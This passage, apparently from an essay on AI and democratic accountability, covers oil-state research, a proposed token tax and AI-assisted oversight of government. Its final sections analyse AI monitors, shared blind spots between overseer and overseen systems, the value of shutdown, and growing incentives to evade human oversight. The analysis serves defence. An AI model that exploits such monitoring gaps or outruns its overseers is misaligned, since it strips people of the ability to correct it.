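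The strength of this argument depends on why governments respond to voters today. Pensioners do little paid work and never serve as soldiers, yet few groups have more influence over elected governments, which suggests that votes matter in their own right. But working people still run the tax offices, courts and barracks, and most of them have reason to protect pensioners because they have parents and expect to grow old themselves. The example therefore does not show how much influence votes would have if hardly anyone worked. The step from lost influence to extinction is much weaker than the earlier ones, because a government that does not need its people may still have no reason to harm them, and people would have many years to respond.

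### What oil states show

Kulveit and colleagues compare the scenario to *rentier states*, which get much of their revenue from sources such as oil and so depend less on taxing their people. Political scientists have tested whether such income weakens democracy and reached different conclusions.

Michael Ross's *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001) used data on 113 states from 1971 to 1997 to test whether a country's oil exports, as a share of its economy, predicted how democratic it was five years later, allowing for income, religion and how democratic it had been before. Countries that exported more oil were markedly less democratic, including outside the Middle East. Exports of other minerals had a similar effect, but farm exports did not. Ross found some support for three explanations: oil-rich governments tax little and spend freely, so people demand less say in government; these governments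 can afford larger security forces; and growth based on oil does not change people's education and work in the ways that usually favour democracy.

Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo argued in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011) that comparing different countries can mislead. An oil state might score 2 out of 10 for democracy and a state without oil 8, but oil cannot explain that gap if it was already there before anyone found the oil. A dictatorship may also depend on oil because it has failed to develop anything else. Haber and Menaldo therefore followed 168 countries over time, using data that went as far back as 1800 and ended in 2006. They also compared resource-rich countries with others in the same region, in case oil had stopped a country from becoming more democratic when its neighbours did. They found no sign that growing reliance on oil and minerals made countries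 less democratic, and several of their tests suggested the opposite.

Ross and Jørgen Juel Andersen responded in 2014 with *The Big Oil Change*, which used Haber and Menaldo's data. Foreign companies kept much of the profit from oil in developing countries until the 1970s, when governments took control of the industry. Andersen and Ross allowed the effect of oil to differ before and after that change, and found that oil hindered transitions to democracy only in the later period. Haber and Menaldo had averaged the two periods together. The later period is short, though, and many other things changed in the same years.

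If Andersen and Ross are right, oil income matters politically once the government collects it. AI profits now go mainly to private companies, so a state would resemble an oil state only if it taxed those companies heavily or took them over.

The comparison is also imperfect because most of the evidence concerns dictatorships that stayed dictatorships, whereas the scenario begins with a working democracy. Norway was a firmly established democracy when it found oil in 1969, and it still is one. But oil supplies only money, so an oil-rich ruler still needs human soldiers, police and clerks, any of whom may refuse an order. AI could both supply money and replace these people. The oil studies therefore cannot rule out a stronger effect from AI, even if Haber and Menaldo are right about oil.

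Some oil states also show that citizens can lack political power without being poor. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) write in *Position* that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, but average incomes in Saudi Arabia and Oman are high. Citizens of those two countries receive subsidies and public services but cannot vote out the ruler who provides them. A rich state funded by AI could likewise look after its people well for as long as it chose to.

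### Taxing the use of AI

Governments raise much of their money from wages, so they would need another source if AI did most of the work. Irwin and colleagues quote a formula by the economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood for the most that a government can raise from labour, as a share of the whole economy. If L is labour's share of income and ε measures how strongly people cut back taxable work as taxes rise, the limit is

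L / (1 + εL)

If ε is 1 and labour's share falls from 60%, roughly its level in the United States, to 20%, the limit drops from 37.5% to 16.7%.

To help close such a gap, Irwin and colleagues propose research on a *token tax*. Tokens are the small pieces of text that a language model reads and writes, and AI companies commonly charge by the token. At a rate of 10%, a company that bills a customer $1 would owe the government another 10 cents. The country where the customer uses the model would collect the money, which would help countries without a leading AI company. Companies could misreport their token counts, so the cloud provider that runs the model would check them. If that failed, the provider would apply a rate based on average use, and as a last resort it would inspect the system from inside. Irwin and colleagues have not yet worked out how to handle people who run a model on their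 own machines.

The token tax would not replace much of the lost revenue by itself. In an economy of 1,000 billion euros, the fall in labour's share described above would reduce the maximum that labour taxes could raise by 208 billion. To raise that much, a 10% token tax would need taxable sales of 2,080 billion euros, more than twice the size of the economy. Irwin and colleagues would tax only final consumers, to avoid discouraging investment, so an insurer that replaced 500 clerks with AI would pay nothing on the tokens it used. A general sales tax would reach the insurer's customers, and a profits tax would reach its owners, so a government would probably need all three taxes.

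Kulveit and colleagues argue that if the state used the taxes to pay everyone a generous income, the political problem would get worse. A government that depends on its citizens' taxes has to bargain with them, but it would have less reason to if they depended on its payments. A household that gets 2,000 euros a month from the state and returns 200 in tax when it spends the money counts as a taxpayer, but it has nothing to withhold. Irwin and colleagues accept the danger, and want governments to pass such taxes while they still have an incentive to look after citizens. An early law would help only if later governments had reason to keep it.

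Shares in AI companies would protect citizens better than a monthly government payment, because the income would not depend on each year's budget. They would still protect citizens less than jobs do. A government that drives away its nurses or engineers loses their work, but confiscated shares keep earning money for whoever holds them. Taxes and shares can therefore preserve living standards and public services without making the state depend on its people again.

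### Making government cheaper to check

A more hopeful reply is that AI will help overseers as much as it helps the institutions they oversee. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) describes a "capability-accountability trap" that dates back to the regulation of American railways in the 1880s. New technology requires expert agencies, but courts, legislators and the public struggle to understand what experts do. Lawmakers and judges responded by demanding records, reasons and procedures, which have also become hard to follow. The US Environmental Protection Agency recently took three years to revise a single number, the limit on fine particles in the air, and in doing so processed 700,000 comments and published a 200-page explanation.

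Caputo reads the US Supreme Court's recent decisions as an attempt to simplify government. In June 2026, for example, the court ended Congress's power to protect the heads of expert agencies from dismissal by the president. That makes it clearer whom to blame, but Caputo argues that it sacrifices expertise when government needs more of it. AI could instead make complicated decisions easier to understand. A court or a committee could use it to search the whole record, translate the technical parts and pick out the assumptions the conclusion depends on.

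Agencies use AI too, and reported more than 3,600 uses in the US government's 2025 inventory. Caputo proposes that each agency keep a file on every system that contributes to a decision, recording the system's purpose, test results and successive versions. Under the proposal, an update that in effect changed the rule the system applies would need the same procedure as a change to the rule itself. If a new version of the model that ranks homes for insulation grants began to favour rural houses, the ministry would have to announce the change and hear objections. Courts would also give more weight to an agency's decision if the agency had audited its AI to a set standard. One audit can cover thousands of decisions, so the cost of oversight could grow more slowly than the number of decisions.

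Estonia plans a modest version of this for voters. ERR News' *Finance ministry to use artificial intelligence in its election promises analysis* reports that the ministry has estimated the cost of parties' promises before every parliamentary election since 2007. For the spring 2027 election, it wants an AI tool to split each platform into separate promises, sort them by subject and find related plans, budgets and earlier estimates. Analysts would review and complete the work. The ministry was still looking for a company to build the tool, which would be far less capable than the systems in this scenario.

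The most useful part of the ministry's plan may be letting anyone connect their own AI system to its collection of budgets, development plans and past analyses. An opposition party could then check the ministry's estimate for the party's tax plan against the same documents. This matters because the ministry answers to the sitting government. The party would still depend on the ministry to put the right documents in the collection. The ministry also plans to cover only parties with a full list of candidates, to keep the workload manageable. A tool that reduced the preparatory work would weaken that reason for leaving small parties out.

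The remedies from Caputo and the Estonian ministry address what overseers know, but that may not be enough. In the case of the humanities grants, an AI reader could have exposed the faulty reasons on DOGE's lists within minutes, but the chairman or a court would still have had to act on its findings. Both remedies rely on officials whom the government cannot simply bypass.

### When an AI overseer adds control

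Whether AI can help a parliament keep control depends partly on whether parliament has enough different responses to the problems that can arise. In 1956 the British cybernetics researcher W. Ross Ashby formulated the *law of requisite variety*, according to which a controller needs as many different responses as the system it controls has relevant states. Two states count as one if the same response deals with both. If a grants programme can go wrong in 12 ways that each need their own remedy, and parliament has 4 remedies, parliament cannot correct at least 8 of the faults, however well informed its members are.

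*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) applies the law to people and institutions, and distinguishes what a controller could do from what it will actually do. In 2014 the Swiss air force had the aircraft to respond to an incident but worked only office hours, so it had to call on France and Italy when one occurred outside those hours. A parliament that may amend every programme but meets too rarely to do so has the same problem. Chin and colleagues give the example of a democracy that cannot correct its mistakes in time because its elections are too far apart and it has no way to remove a dangerous leader between them.

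The law also explains why the power to stop a system is valuable. Stopping is a single response that deals with many different faults, including ones nobody predicted. A parliament that can tolerate a shutdown therefore needs a much smaller range of responses than one that has to repair each fault while the system runs. As a state comes to rely on AI for its revenue, administration and security, a shutdown becomes intolerable, and parliament has to find a separate remedy for every fault just when its members and staff understand the system least.

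An AI overseer can supply some of it by recognising faults that people would miss and working out a remedy for each. This adds to parliament's control if people can check what the overseer finds. Suppose it reports that two companies received payment for insulating the same house and attaches both invoices. A clerk can confirm the fraud in a minute, even though it took a machine to find the invoices among a million payments. In electricity dispatch, too, an auditor could prove that an answer was the cheapest without having to find it. But if the overseer reports that the allocator's plan is on balance in the public interest, members can only trust the overseer instead of the allocator, or ask a third system.

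An overseer also has to make different mistakes from the system it watches. If the allocator's own checks miss 20% of faults and an independent overseer misses 20% of those, only 4% get through. If the two share a model and its blind spots, as many as 20% could get through. Independence may be hard to achieve. Chin and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2025 three companies supplied 88% of the language models that businesses used through paid connections. A parliament could require a different supplier, but rival companies train their models on overlapping data, so their mistakes may still coincide. Random audits by people would help detect these shared mistakes, though they seldom catch rare ones.

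AI can also increase the number of situations that overseers have to handle. Chin and colleagues point to courts, which have to examine fabricated evidence that costs almost nothing to produce. An agency could use AI to publish ten times as many rules, and lobbyists could use it to send ten times as many comments on each. Human auditors may also lose their skills. Chin and colleagues cite a study of doctors who regularly used AI during bowel examinations and then found fewer growths. An audit office that let AI read every file for ten years might have nobody left who could tell when the AI was wrong.

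If the overseer can only report to a committee, a fast-moving allocator can spend the money before the committee meets. Letting the overseer halt any payment on its own judgement would allow it to respond in time, but would also make it a second allocator with a bias of its own. Chin and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between variety and alignment, because rules that keep a subordinate in line usually also reduce what it can do. One compromise is to let the overseer delay a payment for a few days but not cancel it or redirect the money. A mistaken delay does limited harm, and a person decides what happens next.

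A state could keep some of its dependence on people by requiring human officers to command its armed forces, human judges to decide cases, and named officials to release each month's money after a vote in parliament. If enough of them refused an unlawful order, they could make it fail, which a legal right to object does not guarantee. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig note that laws and public preferences may keep people in charge of such decisions even where machines would be more efficient. Kulveit and colleagues also favour mandatory human oversight but expect it to work only temporarily, because the incentive to evade it grows with the value it sacrifices. A country that adopts such limits alone may fall behind others that do not, so they think the limits will last only if countries agree on them.
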